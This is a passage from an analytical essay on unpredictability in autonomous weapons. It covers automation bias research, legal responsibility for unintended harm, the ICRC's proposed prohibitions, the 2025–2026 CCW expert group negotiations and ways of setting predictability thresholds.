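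### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

An operator with enough time may still accept a system's mistake because of automation bias, which is excessive reliance on automated advice. In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer that was usually right about when to act. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3% of those events. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

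The participants were students, not soldiers, and nobody's life depended on them. But the experiment shows why adding a person to a system may achieve less than expected. The students with the computer could see the same gauges as the others but watched them less closely.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on how knowledge of AI affects people's trust in it in a national security setting. A representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with advice from a human or an AI, and the experiment varied how competent the adviser was said to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser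 also affected the results.

This suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it takes operators only to the stage where people trust the machine too much. The study does not establish that, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone.

Evidence from soldiers is scarcer. In May 2025, researchers ran a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias among military personnel, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The army also selects its cadets, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their training. The cadets were answering a survey and were not tired, frightened or under fire.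 The crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 had also had military training, in which they were taught to trust the system.

By a rough calculation, if the munition's error rate is 1%, an operator who stops 60% of the false matches would reduce the risk of a wrongful attack during a two-hour search of 100 km² from 33% to about 15%. The real benefit may be smaller, because the vehicles that the software mistakes for tanks may also look like tanks to the operator. An operator who sees only the image that misled the software is hardly an independent check.

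The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* argues that a single program that advises people on targets may combine several judgements that different people used to make, leaving the last person in the chain able only to accept or reject the result. To avoid approving results automatically, that person needs time and a second source of information. Many armies want such software to speed decisions up, but the ICRC notes that armies have already recognised "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing of decisions, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

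### Is a soldier any more predictable?

A general who sends a patrol into a village does not know whom its members will shoot. If a general can command soldiers whose actions are unforeseeable, it is fair to ask why unforeseeable actions by a munition should be a special problem. This is a good objection to the view that control means knowing every action in advance, because no commander has ever had that knowledge.

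One difference between a soldier and a munition is that the soldier can understand what an order is for. A soldier ordered to destroy armoured vehicles who finds children playing on a tank knows that the commander did not mean that tank at that moment. Commanders rely on this understanding when they give short orders and leave the details to others. A soldier who is unsure can also ask. The munition has only its target profile, so the commander has to anticipate before launch that children might be there.

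Soldiers also have legal duties of their own. The ICRC stresses that the people who carry out an attack, as well as those who plan it, must judge whether it is lawful. When a commander sends a patrol, the commander judges the situation in advance and the soldiers judge it again when they see the target. Nobody makes that second judgement when the commander launches the munition. This seems the strongest reply to the objection, because it requires only that soldiers be present and answerable for what they do, not that they be wise or kind. An army can also court-martial a soldier who shoots a prisoner, which may deter others.

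Soldiers are also less likely to make mistakes at the same time than munitions that share a flaw are to malfunction together, so a commander who loses control of one soldier may still control the rest.

All this assumes that soldiers use their understanding well, but they often fail to, as when they panic, take revenge or follow unlawful orders. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually behave better than people in war, because they feel neither fear nor anger and don't need to shoot first to save themselves. If he is right, more civilians would die if soldiers were preferred to machines, and the victims' families would have little reason to care that a person had made the second judgement.

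Article 57 gives this argument some legal force. The ICRC uses the duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm to argue for weapons that people can stop. But the same duty would favour an autonomous weapon if the commander had good reason to expect it to cause less harm than the alternatives. The alternative to the munition may be a barrage of shells on a wood where someone reported engines, rather than a careful patrol.

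But an average from trials is not enough to show that the machine errs less often. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 2% of the civilian vehicles they meet and the munitions 1%. Out of 1,000 such vehicles, soldiers would attack 20 and the munitions 10. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that this battlefield will trigger an unknown flaw that makes the software misidentify half of all vehicles. If nobody stops the launches, the average number of wrongful attacks by the munitions rises to about 35. Whether they are safer than soldiers then depends on a small probability that nobody has measured. Arkin's claim is more plausible for a narrow task in familiar surroundings than for war in general, because armies can test soldiers and machines on the same scenes when the task is narrow and the surroundings are familiar.

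### Who answers for harm that nobody intended?

Most war crimes require more than carelessness. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, judges may generally convict only people who acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as civilian deaths, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who launches one munition with a one-in-three chance of attacking a civilian vehicle probably meets neither condition.

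The number of launches may change this. If an army launches 100 such munitions over separate areas and their errors are independent, it can expect about 33 wrongful attacks, and several are practically certain. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die, even though nobody could say which ones. If the danger were instead a 1% chance of a flaw shared by all 100 munitions, there would most likely be no wrongful attacks, and that argument would fail even though the worst case would be far worse.

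Some courts have accepted less than full knowledge. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness is enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, but negligence is not. A reckless person is aware of a risk and takes it without justification. Whether a commander was reckless therefore depends partly on the source of the unpredictability. A commander who had no reason to suspect a hidden software flaw was not reckless about it, but one who had read that the munition fails in snow and launched it over snow may well have been.

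Not knowing which vehicle the munition would attack is a weaker excuse, because the commander was aware of this uncertainty at launch and may have knowingly risked harm that nobody could have described in advance. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon without knowing whether things other than enemy vehicles could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. Quéguiner cites a similar opinion about ordinary bombing, that an attack on mere suspicion could be a war crime because a lack of information does not excuse the attacker.

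Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did nothing to prevent or punish them. This rule does not extend easily to a munition, which cannot commit a crime. A commander who should have known that a soldier would shoot civilians can go to prison, but one who should have known that a munition would do so may have been only negligent.

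The problem also arises with crewed weapons. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building after their equipment failed to guide them to the right place. US Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary punishments, and none faced criminal charges. An autonomous weapon might make a similar mistake without any crew having misidentified the target.

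Blame may also fall on whoever was closest to the weapon, as it did on the Patriot's tactical director. An operator with 20 seconds and a misleading picture could be blamed in the same way. Quéguiner describes a fairer principle for ordinary attacks, in which everyone in the chain is responsible for their own part. The intelligence service is responsible for unreliable information, and the planners are responsible if they have sound information but decide badly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. For the munition, the chain would also include the engineers who chose the training images, the testers, and the officials who approved it for that kind of country. Each may have made a small, understandable mistake, and possibly none of those mistakes would amount to a crime.

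States can be responsible when no individual is guilty. Quéguiner notes that breaches of the duty to take precautions entail international responsibility, and Additional Protocol I requires a state to pay compensation for violations by its armed forces if the case demands it. That could help victims without proof of what a commander was thinking. Someone would still have to show that there was a violation and not an accident, which requires an account of what the weapon did and why. In a 2021 joint submission quoted by Kayser and Pletsch, ten states argued that a weapon whose behaviour nobody can explain would "prevent investigation after the fact". If the munition has destroyed itself and sent nothing back, investigators may be unable to tell whether it hit the bus because of a flaw in its software, an enemy's trick or a commander's bad choice of area.

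## Should unpredictable weapons be banned, and where would the line be drawn?

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons and limit the rest. It would ban those whose effects, because of their design or use, "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and those that target people.

The ICRC's first prohibition concerns outcome unpredictability, because it refers to a weapon's effects. A ban on weapons with unforeseeable actions would be too broad. It would outlaw a ship's close-in gun, a defence that few people object to, because the crew never know exactly when it will fire. The ICRC's wording would allow the gun over open sea, where its effects are easy to foresee. Technical unpredictability matters under this rule only when it makes the effects harder to foresee. A munition that fails to find half the tanks it should, and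 then crashes in an empty field, is unreliable but would not break the rule.

"Understood" and "explained" require more than "predicted". A state that had thoroughly tested an opaque classifier might know the likely range of its effects without being able to explain any single attack. Whether that would be enough depends on how states interpret "sufficiently", which the proposal does not define.

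The ICRC proposed limits on what, where and for how long the autonomous weapons that remained lawful may attack, along with human supervision and a way to switch them off. The limits on use mainly reduce operational unpredictability, but they can also affect whether the prohibition applies. For example, the hypothetical loitering munition might have unforeseeable effects over 100 km² of farmland but not over a small, empty stretch of desert.

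A ban on unpredictable weapons could not replace the existing test for indiscriminate ones, because a weapon can be indiscriminate even if its users can understand, predict and explain its effects. A munition that always destroyed every vehicle in a square would be one example.

### Predictability in the Geneva talks

Most of the diplomacy has taken place in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which adopts its reports by consensus. Its 2019 report listed predictability, explainability and reliability among the characteristics that states might need to clarify, but did not make them requirements for a weapon. In 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the experts agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, train operators, and not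 deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law.

Later in 2023, states asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not contain the words "predictability" or "reliability". Its closest equivalent is a ban on using an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL", in the situation where forces use it. (IHL is international humanitarian law.)

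This clause also concerns outcome unpredictability, but it applies only to use, whereas the ICRC's proposal would prohibit weapons because of their design too. It requires people to be able to limit a weapon's effects, though not to explain them, so it would rule out the munition that predictably destroys every vehicle in a square. Because the clause refers to what the law already requires, a state could argue that it prohibits nothing new.

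The December text also says that states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. They should ensure that it cannot "significantly" change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. They should also test the weapon, with realistic simulations of its use, to understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. These measures address technical unpredictability, although the text does not name it and only recommends them.

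Robert in den Bosch discussed this text online in January 2026 with observers, who included campaigners and states outside the convention. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some of them complained that "previously agreed language on predictability, traceability, and reliability" was missing. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems. Others objected that testing, training and legal reviews were only recommendations, and that the word "significantly" weakened the rule on machine learning. At the next formal session, in March, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued that people cannot adequately understand a system's effects unless the system is predictable and reliable.

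Delegates seem to have restored the missing words in a later draft, because several accounts describe their removal in September. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists a new rolling text dated 5 June, a draft report of 7 July and a revised draft of 3 September, which the experts discussed in the last week of their mandate.

### The report of 4 September 2026

The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final version also dropped ethical considerations and references to design and development.

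In den Bosch summarised the report a week later for the committee preparing the Review Conference, which examines the whole convention every five years. His remarks appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A second United Nations transcript, from the hours before adoption, records how Turkey interpreted several paragraphs. The table compares these accounts with the December text.

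| Subject | Text of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | No mention | No mention |
| Effects | Prohibits use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances |
| Testing | Recommends testing, with realistic simulations | Includes a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life |
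| Legal review | States "should" conduct one | States "must" conduct one |
| Control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

The final report also restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch. In his summary, in den Bosch did not single out testing from the other measures to reduce risk.

*The Washington Post* attributed the deletions to the United States and Russia. The Indian news agency IANS, summarizing the article in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, says the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day and removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The *Post* relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen, and neither government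 commented. Austria's delegate similarly told the preparatory committee, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The requirement that the two delegations reportedly removed concerned how a weapon operates, so it would have directly addressed technical and operational unpredictability. The remaining text concerns effects. The difference may matter little in principle, since an army that does not know how its munition performs in snow cannot understand the effects of using it there. But the remaining text is harder for lawyers to apply. An official could ask a manufacturer to show that a weapon operates predictably, but "anticipated effects" depend on a place and a mission that the manufacturer may never hear about. Losing traceability also makes it harder to investigate an attack.

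The wording on control was a compromise. Laura Varella of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (2026) that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control", but the final phrase attaches it only to "judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate explained that the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

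Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that each "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and creates no new ones. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the paragraph on legal reviews would not bind it to Article 36 of that protocol. It also said that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The group also had to describe which weapons it was discussing. Just before adoption, in den Bosch recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a category of targets from a specific group that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation. A munition sent to find armoured vehicles falls within the description because it selects among members of a category. If its commander instead sends it against a column of six tanks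 that a scout has found, it apparently falls outside, even though nobody knows which tank it will hit. The distinction makes sense for operational unpredictability, which is much lower in the second case, but the software could still mistake a bus on the same road for one of the tanks.

### The November conference

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The experts had recommended that it endorse their elements and decide by consensus on the group's future work. Before it opened, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument.

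Support for such negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) traces the growth from a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, of which 70 were parties to the convention and so could take part in its decisions. At the conference's mid-point, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for a binding instrument at 98 states. These counts come from campaigners who want a treaty, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, gives a similar figure, around 100. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal that most of them support.

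The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Russia had told the preparatory committee in September that it considers existing humanitarian law fully applicable, sees no convincing argument for further restrictions, and expects autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, including for compliance with that law. It accepts human control but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient. China told the committee that it supported developing rules for new technologies within the convention and wanted a mandate that all sides could accept.

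Early on Saturday 21 November, the experts received a two-year mandate to work out an instrument and advise states on whether to make it legally binding, for example as a new protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

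The ICRC regretted the result. It urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict other autonomous weapons, which is essentially what it proposed in 2021. It also pointed to an October 2026 resolution in which 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee called for negotiating an instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. That ban overlaps with the ICRC's but differs from it, because people could lack control over a weapon whose effects they can predict very well.

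### Would a ban add anything to existing law?

The strongest argument against a new prohibition is that much of it would be redundant. The law already forbids weapons whose effects people cannot limit, and it forbids a commander to launch a munition without any idea of what it will hit. A state that ignores those rules might also ignore a new protocol.

The ICRC answered part of this argument in March, when it told delegates that the text should clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures. Austria also warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A protocol could settle such differences, for example over whether the munition is aimed at a military objective or only at an area of land. It could also require states outside Additional Protocol I, such as Turkey and the United States, to conduct legal reviews if they joined.

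Russia's claim about advantages deserves a more cautious answer, because an autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians than the artillery an army would otherwise use, and a badly drafted ban could prohibit it. That is a reason to draw the line carefully, but it is weak support for having no line. A state that claims such an advantage should be able to produce test results that show it, which is impossible for a weapon whose effects nobody can predict.

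There is a good case for a prohibition if states can specify which weapons it covers. In the 2025 and 2026 texts, that still depends on general phrases such as "as required by IHL".

### Can states set one minimum level?

Holland Michel doubted that anyone could measure predictability in a standard way or set one minimum level for all weapons. Part of the difficulty is that the munition's error rate, the number of vehicles it will meet and the harm from its explosion are separate uncertainties, and a change that improves one may worsen another. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate per vehicle from 1% to 0.5% but lets the munition fly longer, so that it meets 60 civilian vehicles instead of 20. The chance of a wrongful attack rises from 18% to 26%, yet a certificate based on the software alone would record the upgrade as an improvement.

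Whether a weapon counts as unpredictable also depends on who is predicting, so an inspector would have to decide whose knowledge counts. For a rule about use, it should be the knowledge of the people who plan the attack, because they have the legal duty. But the same weapon might then pass in one army and fail in another that trains its officers badly.

A weapon can be predictable and still unacceptable, as a munition that attacked a civilian vehicle on every flight would be. Any workable threshold therefore has to limit harm as well as uncertainty. States have several ways to do this, and each would apply differently to the munition.

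### A fixed error limit

The simplest rule would set one maximum error rate for every weapon. Officials could write that limit into a contract, and manufacturers would know what they had to achieve. The rule would deal mainly with technical unpredictability, because it would require evidence of how the weapon performs.

States would first have to agree on what the percentage measures, and the rule would still miss almost all operational unpredictability. The Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in 2003 were 18% of its engagements but about one per 20,000 coalition sorties, so it would fail a 1% limit by the first measure and easily pass by the second. For the munition, a limit of 1% per civilian vehicle would permit a 5% chance of a wrongful attack if it meets five vehicles and a 55% chance if it meets 80.

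A test can also give the wrong result. Suppose the limit is wrongful attacks on 1% of flights, and a munition passes if it completes 300 flights without one. A munition that makes a wrongful attack on exactly 1% of flights has about a 5% chance of passing. If its maker submits 20 slightly different versions with that same rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. A munition with a rate of only 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing the test. Regulators could reduce the risk from repeated submissions by counting every attempt, but the manufacturer would have to report them all honestly.

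A fixed limit is also useful only to the extent that test conditions match conditions in war. The M85 bomblet, for example, failed far more often at sites in Lebanon than in tests.

### A limit that depends on the place

States could instead fix the risk they will accept from an attack and let the permitted error rate vary with the surroundings. If L is the highest acceptable chance of a wrongful attack and the munition will meet n civilian vehicles, its error rate per vehicle must be no higher than

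q = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/n)

which is roughly L divided by n when L is small. The table sets L at 1%, purely as an illustration. The last column gives the number of independent encounters with civilian vehicles, all without an error, that testers would need to show with 95% confidence that the munition meets the limit.

| Civilian vehicles met | Highest permitted error rate per vehicle | Error-free encounters needed |
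|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 20 | 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| 80 | 0.013% | about 24,000 |

The munition's record of 300 clean flights, each past five civilian vehicles, would only just meet the requirement in the first row. The army would need the equivalent of 4,800 such flights to use it where it would pass 80 vehicles. The army could instead shorten the search, which is often easier.

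This approach deals with technical and operational unpredictability together and resembles the December text's standard of effects that people can anticipate "in the circumstances of their use". Its weakness is that it depends on an estimate of n. If the commander expects five vehicles and a convoy of refugees brings 80, the munition will have passed a test that doesn't match the conditions where it is used. The error rate must also come from trials in similar terrain, or the calculation will look precise but be unsound. The state that wants to use the weapon would also make both estimates.

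A limit on the chance of a wrongful attack per flight also doesn't account for how errors combine. It would apply equally to 100 munitions with independent errors and 100 with one shared flaw, if each munition had the same chance of a wrongful attack. It also doesn't account for how many people an attack would harm, so hitting an empty van would count the same as hitting a full bus.

### Ranking the risks

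A risk-based scheme takes the severity of harm into account. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Alexander Blanchard, Claudio Novelli, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. They examine the factors that produce a risk and how these interact, then place the risk in a matrix by likelihood and severity. Thresholds in the matrix separate the risks a community will tolerate from those it will not. Blanchard and his colleagues want a forum with many kinds of participants to set those thresholds.

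For the munition, the scheme's main advantage is that it can distinguish the two fleets of 100. They make the same number of wrongful attacks on average, but frequent small errors and a rare disaster fall in different parts of the matrix, so a forum could accept the first and reject the second. An attack that might start a war could also be rated as highly severe even if no civilian was near the target. The scheme is the best of the four approaches for outcome unpredictability.

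However, the categories can hide large differences in risk. In the IPCC's usual vocabulary, "unlikely" covers any probability up to 33%. If the matrix used the same terms, a two-hour search of 100 km² with a 1% error rate would be at the edge of "unlikely", although few commanders would describe a one-in-three chance of attacking a civilian vehicle that way. A commander who did not know the error rate or the traffic could only place the risk between 5% and 64%, which is too wide a range for a single category. The scheme needs a rule for such cases, and the safest would be to use the worst plausible figure.

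Blanchard and his colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define the global community whose tolerance should count. Villagers under the flight path and the army that launches the munition would probably set different thresholds. Because the CCW decides by consensus, the most permissive state could veto any strict threshold. A matrix also covers only the failures that someone has foreseen.

### Banning types of weapon or target

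States can avoid most of the measurement by banning a type of weapon outright. The 1997 landmine treaty defines anti-personnel mines by what sets them off (the presence, proximity or contact of a person), not by a failure rate. The 2008 cluster munitions treaty also relies on physical features, which an inspector can check without firing thousands of rounds. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than 4 kg, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself.

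In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting all others to objects that are military objectives by nature. A munition that targets tanks would satisfy both rules. One that targets soldiers would break the first, and one that targets lorries would break the second, because a lorry is a military objective only while an army is using it.

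These rules address operational unpredictability caused by a target's changing status, but they do not make the software more accurate. A munition programmed to attack only tanks may still respond to a bus with a hot engine. Even with perfect software, it could strike a tank beside a clinic.

States could also prohibit a type of software, such as any that keeps learning during a mission. This would reduce technical unpredictability without requiring anyone to measure it, and nobody could evade the ban by arguing about an error rate. The December text was narrower and covered only significant changes to mission parameters. A complete ban would be clearer, but unless states wrote exceptions into it, it would prohibit harmless adjustments, such as a drone learning to compensate for a damaged propeller.

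Compliance would be harder to check than with landmines. Two munitions can look identical from the outside even though one attacks tanks and the other attacks people, and an army could load a new target profile after an inspection. Governments would have to rely partly on records, wreckage and witnesses. An error limit would be even harder to verify, because an inspector would need a test range as well as access to the software.

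### The four rules applied to the munition

| Rule | Result for the munition | Unpredictability it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error limit | May pass everywhere on the strength of one set of trials | Technical, in conditions like the trials | Operational and outcome: how many civilians it meets and how many it could kill |
| Limit that depends on the place | Passes in empty desert, fails in traffic or without local tests | Technical and operational, if the estimates are sound | Severity, shared flaws and unexpected traffic |
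| Risk-based scheme | May pass singly and fail in a large launch | Outcome, including rare disasters | Failures nobody has imagined; disputes over what is tolerable |
| Ban by type of weapon or target | Passes, because it hunts tanks and does not learn in flight | Operational, where a target's status may change; technical, if the ban covers learning in flight | Misidentified vehicles and civilians near a real tank |

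The most workable combination of rules would start with bans on certain types of weapons, because states can agree on these without first agreeing on a numerical limit. The clearest candidates are weapons that target people and weapons that learn during a mission. The remaining weapons need a limit that depends on where they are used, and a separate check on the harm from a large launch. A fixed error limit is useful mainly for rejecting bad software early.

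Even then, states would disagree about whether the acceptable risk was 1%, 0.1%, or the risk from using the nearest artillery battery instead. They could still agree on a rule for weapons whose risk has not been estimated. If a state had to produce evidence from comparable conditions before using a weapon, it could not launch the munition over a town until someone had tested it in one, whatever limit applied afterwards. Armies would dislike this restriction most at the start of a war in unfamiliar country, when they have the least evidence and the strongest reason to launch.
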